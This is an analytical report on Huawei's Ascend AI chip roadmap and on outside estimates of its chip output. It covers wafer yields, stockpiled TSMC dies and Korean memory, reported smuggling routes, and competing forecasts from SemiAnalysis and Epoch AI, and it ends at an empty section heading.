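# Can Huawei make the Ascend chips Eric Xu announced? Outside assessments of production capacity and yields

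## What Xu announced and how chip output is counted

Ascend is a line of artificial-intelligence chips that the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company Huawei designs for data centres. Such chips train AI models and then run them for users, a stage called inference. Huawei launched the first Ascend in 2018 and the more powerful Ascend 910 in 2019, the year US sanctions began to cut the company off from foreign suppliers. Like its American rival Nvidia, Huawei designs its processors and pays another company to manufacture them. Nvidia uses TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker with the world's most advanced production lines. US rules bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which now relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so it makes Huawei's processors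 on a 7nm-class process, roughly two generations behind the one Nvidia uses.

Huawei kept its plans for Ascend chips private for years, until 18 September 2025. That day Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman (a post that senior executives hold in turn), gave dates for the next three years of chips at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. It is unclear whether Huawei can make those chips in large numbers, and outside estimates of its output differ widely.

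### The roadmap and its revision

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, his speech as Huawei published it, Xu (2025) announced four Ascend chips: the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. Each generation would have roughly double the computing power of the one before.

The two 950 chips use the same processor silicon but different memory. Leading AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor so that data can move between them very fast. Xu said Huawei had developed two kinds of its own. The 950PR gets a low-cost version called HiBL 1.0, which is enough for reading a user's prompt and for recommendation systems. The 950DT, meant for training models and generating answers word by word, gets HiZQ 2.0, which has 144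 gigabytes of capacity and 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Xu did not say who would make either kind of memory.

Xu acknowledged, as he had in his speech the year before, that mainland China would lag in semiconductor manufacturing "for a relatively long time" and that Huawei had to build its computing power from the processes it could get. Ma's China Daily report *Huawei unveils new high-performance AI supercomputing clusters despite US sanctions* (2025) also quotes him as saying that "we cannot manufacture at TSMC" and that a single Huawei chip therefore lags behind Nvidia's. TAIBO's *Building the world's strongest computing power, Huawei's Xu Zhijun discusses chip progress* (2025) places that remark at the end of the speech. Huawei's English transcript omits it but includes an admission that the company has no access to advanced process nodes. TMTPost's *Huawei's Ultimate Weapon is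 not AI Chips, Says Huawei's Rotating Chair* (2025) recounts an interview in which Xu put Huawei's chips "one or two generations behind" and said that manufacturing limits had forced the company to find another way.

The other way is to link large numbers of weaker chips. Huawei was already selling the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which joins up to 384 of its 910C chips to work as one computer, and Xu said the company had deployed more than 300 of these SuperPoDs. The new Atlas 950 SuperPoD would hold up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, and 64 of these SuperPoDs would form an Atlas 950 SuperCluster. Both would go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026.

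Xu does not say in the transcript how many chips Huawei will make, but the number each system needs can be calculated from its size. A SuperCluster of 64 SuperPoDs with 8,192 chips each contains 524,288 chips. Huawei rates the cluster at 524 exaflops in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, and one 950DT at one petaflop, or a million billion operations per second. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, so the ratings also give about 524,000 chips. The two figures agree because the cluster's rating is the sum of the chips' theoretical peaks, which can be calculated without building the machine. The Atlas 960 SuperCluster, due a year later, would take more than a million of the next chip.

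A single full-size Atlas 950 SuperCluster therefore needs over half a million finished 950DTs. Announcing it doesn't commit Huawei to making that many by the end of 2026, because Huawei can offer the system for sale without having built one at full size, and customers can buy smaller ones. The known orders and installations are smaller. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, about three tenths of a full SuperCluster. It also describes a 950DT system that started up in Shanghai in September 2026 with room for 1,024 chips.

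Huawei later brought forward the 960, which Xu had scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2027. On 17 September 2026 David Wang, then the rotating chairman, said the chip would come in two versions, the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That put the DT nine months ahead of Xu's date and the PR three months ahead.

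| Chip | Xu's date, September 2025 | Position after Wang's speech, September 2026 | FP8 petaflops per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | On sale since March 2026 | 1 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | Running in a Shanghai cluster | 1 |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | 960DT in Q1 2027, 960PR in Q3 2027 | 2 |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 |
| 980 | Not announced | 2029 | Not given |

The system Wang launched is smaller than the one Xu announced. Xu's Atlas 960 SuperPoD was to hold 15,488 chips, while Wang's Atlas 960E holds up to 4,096 and delivers 8 exaflops in FP8, according to *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026). Xu had given the same rating for the 8,192-chip Atlas 950, so the 960E matches it with half as many chips, each twice as fast. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a dispatch for the state news agency Xinhua, describes 4,096 as an increase from a maximum of 1,024 in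 the previous generation, which is an eighth of the 8,192 Xu had announced for that generation. Huawei may not have dropped the larger designs. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still refers to Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips, and *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) gives 512,000 chips as the upper limit for a SuperCluster of the new 4,096-chip units.

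An earlier launch date is evidence that the design work has gone well, but it doesn't indicate how many chips Huawei can make. A few days after Wang's speech, Shilov reported that the company didn't have enough chips for its home market.

### From wafer to finished chip

A factory makes chips on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. Its capacity is the number of wafers it can start processing each month, called wafer starts. The factory prints many copies of the processor on each wafer, then cuts them apart into pieces called dies.

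Die size strongly affects how many working dies a wafer produces. Epoch AI, a research organisation that models chip supply, puts the processor dies in the 910C at about 665 square millimetres each and those in the 950 at about 400. Dividing the wafer's area by the die's, and using a standard approximation to subtract the incomplete dies around the rim, gives about 80 of the larger dies per wafer and about 143 of the smaller. The share of dies that work, called the die yield, falls as dies get bigger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei moved to smaller dies for the 950.

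A company can store working dies and make them into chips later. Huawei has stockpiled them on a large scale, including some that TSMC made, so its chip output in a given year can exceed what SMIC's wafers would allow.

The chips' memory is made in other factories, which have their own wafer starts and yields. Epoch AI regards HBM as the tightest limit on Huawei in 2026. Xu called the memory in the 950PR a low-cost HBM, but Epoch suspects it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that China already makes in volume. Tom's Hardware noted that the first product to use the 950PR, the Atlas 350 card, has 112 gigabytes of memory rather than the chip's full 128. Huawei may have reduced the memory because it was scarce, or just to make the card cheaper.

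A packaging plant mounts the processor dies and the memory side by side, usually on an interposer, a thin base of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The finished device is the package, which is what most people mean by a chip. A 910C package contains two processor dies. Packaging has a yield too, and a bad package can waste good dies and memory.

Put together, the number of finished chips is

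packaging yield × the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packages the plant can assemble).

Suppose SMIC processes 1,000 wafers of 910C dies. That makes 80,000 dies. If half of them work, there are 40,000, enough for 20,000 packages, and if nine packages in ten come out well, Huawei has 18,000 chips. Now suppose that it has memory for only 12,000 packages. Output falls to 10,800, and 16,000 good dies go into store. In that position more wafers would add nothing except to the store, while more memory would add chips immediately. (The yields here are invented for the arithmetic.)

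### What a published number counts

At the end of September 2025, Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plan for 2026, citing people familiar with it. Gulf News ran the full story as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025). Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910Cs, roughly twice the 2025 figure, and to raise output across the Ascend line to as many as 1.6 million dies, enough for 700,000 chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so the 910Cs account for 1.2 million. The other 400,000 dies were for 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies in each package, due late in 2026.

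The 2025 figure in that report, up to one million dies, needs the same care. It could mean 500,000 packages if every chip had two dies, or a million if every chip had one. Writing for the financial site Wallstreetcn, 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, cites a count by the market researcher IDC that Huawei shipped about 812,000 accelerator cards in China in 2025. This need not conflict with Bloomberg's figure of roughly 300,000 910Cs for the year, because IDC's total covers Huawei's accelerator cards in general and Bloomberg's covers one model.

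Forecasts can also be misleading to compare when they use different units. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million finished units, more than double Bloomberg's 700,000. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million for the same year looks close to Epoch AI's estimate, but it doesn't count finished units. Epoch AI also converts its estimate into 880,000 H100-equivalents, which measure computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 chip.

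Reports may also differ in which dies they count. Bloomberg's sources described a four-die chip for late 2026, when the 950DT is also due, while Epoch AI counts two processor dies in the 950. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows two large dies with what seem to be smaller input-output dies at their sides, so both descriptions may fit the same design if Bloomberg's sources included the smaller dies, though nobody has confirmed this. By Epoch AI's count, the 524,288 chips in a full SuperCluster need about 1.05 million processor dies, before any losses in packaging.

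Bloomberg's figures also included dies that Huawei already had in inventory and used the company's internal yield estimates. They showed what Huawei planned to have available to package and distribute, so they are a poor guide to SMIC's capacity in 2026. If yields fell short of Huawei's estimates, the same wafers would produce fewer chips. Bloomberg's sources called yields underwhelming and said the difficulty of joining two dies in one package partly explained the shortage of 910Cs. The plan was also soon out of date, because it contained no 950PR, and by March 2026 two insiders were saying that Huawei meant to ship around 750,000 of them that year, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026).

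The 950PR also shows that a chip's arrival can be dated in several ways. Customers received samples in January 2026, and the Atlas 350 card went on sale in March, which met Xu's first-quarter deadline. RTHK's sources expected mass production to begin in April and full-scale shipments in the second half of the year, while Epoch AI puts the start of mass production in the first quarter. Because full-scale shipments can begin months after launch, a chip can be on time and still contribute very little to that year's total.

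Multiplying a monthly capacity figure by twelve can greatly overstate a year's output when capacity is still growing. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, will go from 5,000 wafer starts per month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI reads the 30,000 as the rate at the end of the year. Multiplying it by twelve gives 360,000 wafers, but if capacity climbs evenly, CXMT starts only about 210,000 during the year. Epoch AI also allows five months between the start of a wafer and the finished chip, so wafers started after July are too late for 2026. The wafers that count are those started from August 2025 to July 2026. If CXMT started no more than 5,000 a month before January and capacity climbs evenly after that, they total at most about 111,000. That is less than a third of 360,000, even though both totals use the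 same estimate of CXMT's growth.

Deployments are the last stage at which chips can be counted, and Huawei publishes those figures more readily. Wang said in September 2026, without giving a breakdown, that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, the Chinese industry's word for systems such as the SuperPoD, to more than 370 customers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identifies them as 910C systems. These hold up to 384 chips each, so 1,000 full systems would contain about 384,000 chips. The total covers a year and a half of deliveries, starting in March 2025, and excludes any 910Cs that Huawei sold in ordinary servers. Wallstreetcn's report, apparently by mistake, attributes the same figure to the newer 950 systems, which would imply more than eight million chips at the 8,192 per system that Xu gave.

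## Physical evidence: TSMC-made dies and stockpiled memory

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that opens finished chips to identify who made their parts, has examined the Ascend 910C, which has two processor dies, and the earlier 910B, which has one. TSMC made the dies in the samples it examined, and Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea made the 910C's memory. At least some of Huawei's output therefore depended on foreign parts that it could no longer buy openly, and its stockpile of these parts limits how many chips it can make without SMIC or a Chinese memory maker.

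### The teardowns

The first result came out in October 2024. TechInsights had bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor to examine the circuits, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), citing people who knew of the unpublished findings, reported that TechInsights had opened at least one device.

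Analysts identify a die's maker by measuring features that differ between production processes, such as transistor density and the spacing of the finest wires, and comparing them with those of chips of known origin. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) gives such measurements for the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. The chip's finest local wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, and its transistor density is 38% below that of Intel's 18A process.

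SMIC's chips are hard to tell from TSMC's because SMIC copied its 7nm technology from TSMC. heise online gave three possible explanations for the 910B result: Huawei had used chips stored since 2020, TSMC was still supplying it directly or through other companies, or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC more exactly than anyone expected. TechInsights had earlier easily identified Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip as SMIC-made, which counts against the last explanation. TSMC later removed most of the doubt by saying that it had stopped making and shipping the 910B chip in October 2024.

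TechInsights (2025) said in August 2025 that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. A forum user's repost of the full story, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, adds that the Samsung and SK Hynix parts came from two different samples, so Huawei was using at least two makers' memory in the same product. TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analysed in 2024, not a newer product. SK Hynix said it had ended all dealings with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business with the companies that US rules restrict, but neither explained how Huawei got the memory.

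A teardown can't show how many such chips exist or what share of 910Cs contain SMIC dies. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in the SemiAnalysis article *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one contained TSMC dies, but they didn't say how many chips there were. Even if half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, three picked at random would all contain TSMC dies one time in eight. The samples also weren't random, since investigators opened whatever they could get, and the mix may have changed as Huawei's stock of TSMC dies ran down.

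### How the dies reached Huawei

The intermediary was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer founded in 2019 and affiliated with the cryptocurrency-equipment company Bitmain. Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in Huawei's device, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*. heise online reasoned that the 910B must be a largely new design, because TSMC had made the original Ascend 910 before the sanctions and would otherwise have recognised it. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) cites a Taiwanese official who confirmed that TSMC halted shipments to the customer that October. TSMC also notified the governments in Taipei and Washington.

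Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7nm wafers through Sophgo. Patel was more cautious in the ChinaTalk interview *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, where he gave a figure of over $500 million for the previous year but said he hadn't been able to validate it personally. In April 2025, the South China Morning Post cited Reuters' sources as saying that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and that the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. If $1 billion were the maximum fine, the sales would have been worth $500 million, which matches the estimate. But the two figures may not be independent, because the SemiAnalysis article also mentions the fine, and its estimate could have been derived from it.

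The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC's work for Sophgo and blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. That month the department also issued the Foundry Rule, which presumes that an advanced chip order is off limits unless the designer is on an approved list. The rule was meant to stop Huawei from repeating the scheme under another company's name. Patel, Nishball and Xie mention a rumour, which they couldn't verify, that a different intermediary was still supplying TSMC wafers to Huawei.

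Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* treats the $1 billion fine on TSMC as already imposed, which seems to be wrong. In February 2026, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) describes this as the second-highest penalty in the history of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, so no $1 billion fine on TSMC had been imposed by February 2026.

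### From dies to chips

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's order, and that they had likely ended up with Huawei. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) repeats that number. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, written by Gregory Allen for CSIS, another Washington think tank, in March 2025, gives a lower figure. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. This figure is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict 2.9 million, and it is the only count based on what officials said.

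If Huawei put all 2.9 million dies into 910Cs, at two each, it could make at most 1.45 million. Patel, Nishball and Xie instead divide the dies between 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. That split uses all 2.9 million dies, so it is possible only if every die works and every package survives assembly.

Allen's industry sources said that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, while Epoch AI assumes 80%. At 75%, the 1.45 million 910Cs would fall to about 1.09 million, and some 725,000 dies would be lost in failed packages.

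| TSMC dies | How Huawei uses them | 910Cs before losses | 910Cs at 75% | 910Cs at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | All in 910Cs | 1.45 million | 1.09 million | 1.16 million |
| 2.9 million | 800,000 in 910Bs, the rest in 910Cs | 1.05 million | 0.79 million | 0.84 million |
| 2 million | All in 910Cs | 1 million | 0.75 million | 0.80 million |

The choice between the two chips affects the result about as much as the dispute over the number of dies. The figures in every row could also be too high, because the counts may include defective dies. Large dies often have defects even at TSMC. Allen cites a defect-free rate of roughly 41.5% for Nvidia's processors when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020.

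### The memory stockpile

Huawei's stock of foreign memory was similar in size. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung alone sent 11.4 million stacks of HBM to China, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Epoch AI also starts from 13 million, but it probably took that figure from SemiAnalysis rather than making its own count.

Buyers had months of warning before the US restricted HBM sales to all of China. The plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, the government announced the rule on 2 December, and companies had until 31 December to comply. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped seven million of its 11.4 million stacks that December. At $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses elsewhere in its model, those seven million stacks would have been worth about $1.7 billion. Samsung had HBM to spare because it had struggled to sell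 it to Western makers of AI chips.

Before the deadline, Samsung could still lawfully sell HBM to many Chinese companies, though Huawei was already under sanctions. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Allen's industry sources also described purchases, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies, that would cover at least a year of Huawei's planned production. Allen called the delay "an egregious failure with strategic consequences".

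A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI assumes that each stockpiled stack holds 16, so a package needs eight stacks. Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million packages, of which 1.2 million would survive at a 75% packaging yield. But other Chinese chip designers also wanted memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the total, or 10.4 million stacks, enough for 1.3 million packages. The TSMC dies could supply 1.45 million packages, so memory was the tighter limit if Huawei got 80% of the stacks, but the dies were if it got all of them. There is little direct evidence of Huawei's share. Epoch AI estimates that by the start of 2026 Huawei had enough of this memory left for 280,000 more 910Cs.

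### Memory smuggled after the ban

The December 2024 rule bans exports of loose HBM stacks, but restrictions on packages that combine memory with a processor depend on the processor's performance. Patel, Nishball and Xie alleged in April 2025 that traders were exploiting this. By their account, CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, sent HBM2E to a chip-design company called Faraday, which had it packaged with a cheap logic die. Faraday then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder, remove the memory and discard the processor. Patel and his coauthors suspected that the solder had a deliberately low melting point.

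Their main evidence for the scale of the trade was that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the controls took effect. Epoch AI used the same kind of evidence to estimate how much memory was smuggled. It assumes that all of the two companies' revenue above a normal baseline came from restricted memory sold at $15 a gigabyte, and that 80% of this memory went to Huawei. This adds about 150,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or roughly 15% of the total. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate "highly speculative".

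A distributor's revenue can rise for many reasons, and even if all of the excess came from restricted HBM, doubling the assumed price would halve the estimated quantity. The type of memory is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis described the CoAsia shipments as HBM2E, but Epoch AI assumes the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E because the 950DT needs memory at least that fast. If it was HBM2E, it could not have been used in 950DTs. By September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believed this route had closed because the companies' revenues had returned to normal.

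Newer testimony supports the account of how the memory is smuggled. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information, whose reporters spoke to smugglers and Huawei customers. One smuggler runs a design firm that makes processors too weak for data centre use. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Many memory stacks crack or warp when workshops in China remove them, so even a reliable count of smuggled stacks would overstate the usable memory.

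Huawei has reportedly told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find their own. A Shenzhen broker said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. That price suggests that smugglers are meeting only a small part of demand, but it doesn't show how much memory they supply. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that the investigation relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures or company names.

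The origin of Huawei's newest memory is also unknown. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) notes that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume and that Huawei hasn't named the source of the HBM it is shipping under its own name. A teardown of a 950DT could show whether the memory dies are Chinese or Korean.

### Packaging capacity

Outsiders know much less about how many packages Huawei's partners can assemble. The yields from Allen and Epoch AI give the share that survives assembly, but not how many packages a plant can start in a month. Patel said in the ChinaTalk interview that Huawei has an advanced packaging factory, but he didn't give its capacity. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have done it for foreign customers for decades. Its forecasts through 2028 assume that memory will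 run short before packaging does, and it acknowledges that they would be upper limits if packaging were the tighter constraint.

There also seems to be no public estimate of any stock of interposers or other packaging materials. Huawei's packaging plants would have to start about 111,000 packages a month to finish a million 910Cs in a year at a 75% yield.

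## Models of supply: SMIC's wafers, yields and memory

As Huawei uses up its TSMC dies and Korean memory, its output depends increasingly on what SMIC and China's memory makers can supply. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI have both modelled that supply and conclude that Huawei will run short of memory before it runs short of processor dies. But for 2026, SemiAnalysis expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips if Huawei got no more foreign memory, while Epoch AI expects 1.5 million.

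### Why SMIC patterns its wafers repeatedly

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The machines that SMIC can buy use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet machines use 13.5 nanometres, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains. A single exposure at 193 nanometres can print lines as close as about 80 nanometres apart. The finest wires on N+3, SMIC's newest process, repeat every 32.5 nanometres, so SMIC has to make them in stages.

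Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, worked out the stages from cross-sections of a Huawei phone chip. To make the transistors' fins, the factory prints ridges 128 nanometres apart, coats the sides of each ridge with a thin film and then removes the ridge, leaving two thin walls. Repeating the procedure on the walls gives four lines for every original ridge, 32 nanometres apart. The finest wires also appear to need two rounds. TSMC's N6 process fits almost as many transistors per square millimetre but needs only one round for its finest wires.

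Every extra round adds masks and processing steps, and each new pattern has to line up with those beneath it. Wafers also pass through the same machines more often, so a factory finishes fewer of them. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that pace, SMIC had to start wafers by about the end of April 2026 for the chips to be finished that year.

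### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own factories

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at nearly 50,000 wafers a month that year. That September, Patel and colleagues estimated that capacity at 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures they called conservative.

Nikkei's sources gave a much lower number than SemiAnalysis's 45,000. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites them as saying in February 2026 that all of China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Nikkei counted output and SemiAnalysis counted capacity, but that explains the gap only if more than half of SMIC's advanced lines were idle during a shortage. SemiAnalysis's figure also looks high for a conservative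 estimate, because Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 for the much broader category of everything at 22nm and below.

Ascend gets only part of this capacity. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The article relied on a snippet of the bank's report posted on social media. Huawei's phone processors and the AI chips of Cambricon, a Chinese rival, use the same family of processes. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported.

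Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, the fourth most of any company. They cited reports that the factories they believe Huawei controls could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, which now looks too early. In February 2026, TrendForce described Huawei-linked chipmakers as still preparing to make advanced chips. One, PengXinWei, was running pilot lines, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, was aiming for processes finer than 10nm. SMIC may also get help from Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong.

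### Yield and die size

Two banks put SMIC's yield on Ascend dies at about 30% in 2025. Morgan Stanley expected that yield by the end of the year. Mizuho's Vijay Rakesh, quoted by Wccftech, gave the same figure and estimated more than 700,000 Ascend 910-series chips for the year. Tom's Hardware reported a yield of roughly 20% for Cambricon's chips, which SMIC also makes.

More recent reports are less precise. In December 2025, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) confirmed that SMIC was using N+3 to make a Huawei phone chip. The firm's analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expected "significant yield challenges" because the wires are so close together. SMIC's gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) notes that SMIC attributed the fall mainly to depreciation of new equipment, while the Chinese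 news site Sina blamed low 7nm yields. Later in 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that SMIC still got substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC, but gave no percentage.

The effect of die size is easier to calculate. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die has none is

yield = exp(−defect density × die area).

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and assumes 70% of its dies work. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, and about 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. The table also shows the result if the banks' 30% yield is right for the 910C's die. Its die counts are the wafer's area divided by the die's area, ignoring losses at the edge.

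| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 106 | 177 |
| Yield, if 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work | 18% | 35% |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 9 | 31 |
| Yield, if 30% of 910C dies work | 30% | 48% |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 16 | 43 |

The smaller dies therefore give Huawei roughly three times as many chips from each wafer. The real gain may be smaller, because SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2 and the 950 on N+3, whose finer wires probably cause more defects. But a chip designer can switch off faulty cores and sell the die in a weaker product, which raises the share of dies it can use. Defects also tend to cluster, so the formula understates the yield of large dies.

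SMIC would have enough wafers for the 950 even at pessimistic yields. After edge losses, a wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, of which 50 work at a 35% yield. If 80% of packages survive assembly, a million 950s need 2.5 million working dies, or about 4,200 wafers a month. That is less than Morgan Stanley's estimate of 7,000 and about a fifth of Nikkei's 20,000. If the yield were only 10%, Huawei would need nearly 15,000 wafers a month, and whether SMIC could supply them would depend on which capacity estimate is right.

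### SemiAnalysis's forecast of a fall

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They rejected a figure of 200,000 that was circulating at the time. IDC later counted about 812,000 cards shipped in China in 2025, which is very close to their 2025 estimate, though cards and chips are not quite the same unit.

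By their account, memory was already limiting production. SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but Huawei wouldn't have enough HBM to turn them all into chips. They expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of the year, and CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than five million if memory were unlimited.

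For the low figure, Patel and colleagues assumed that no smuggled memory reached Huawei and that Huawei would keep building chips around HBM. They considered slower kinds of memory, including LPDDR, but judged them unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a rise

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. It gets the 2026 total by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The computing power figures in the table come from applying Epoch AI's conversion method to each line.

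| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Huawei's reported target |
| 910C | Stockpiled Korean HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | Stockpile less past use, plus smuggling |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM wafer starts |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | Distributors' excess revenue |
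| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

Half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000, is a target that Huawei reportedly set itself. Epoch AI took that figure from Tom's Hardware and checked only whether CXMT made enough LPDDR to support it. Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. The match is weak evidence that Huawei can ship that many, because both numbers rest at least partly on the company's own plans.

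Sales figures allow a rough check. In May 2026 Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, based on existing orders, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The 2025 revenue works out to about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips. At that average price, $12 billion would buy 1.28 million chips. Later orders or a larger share of cheaper chips could account for the rest of the 1.5 million. A price rise would mean fewer chips, however, and Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR has become about 20% more expensive.

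### How the 950PR gets by without HBM

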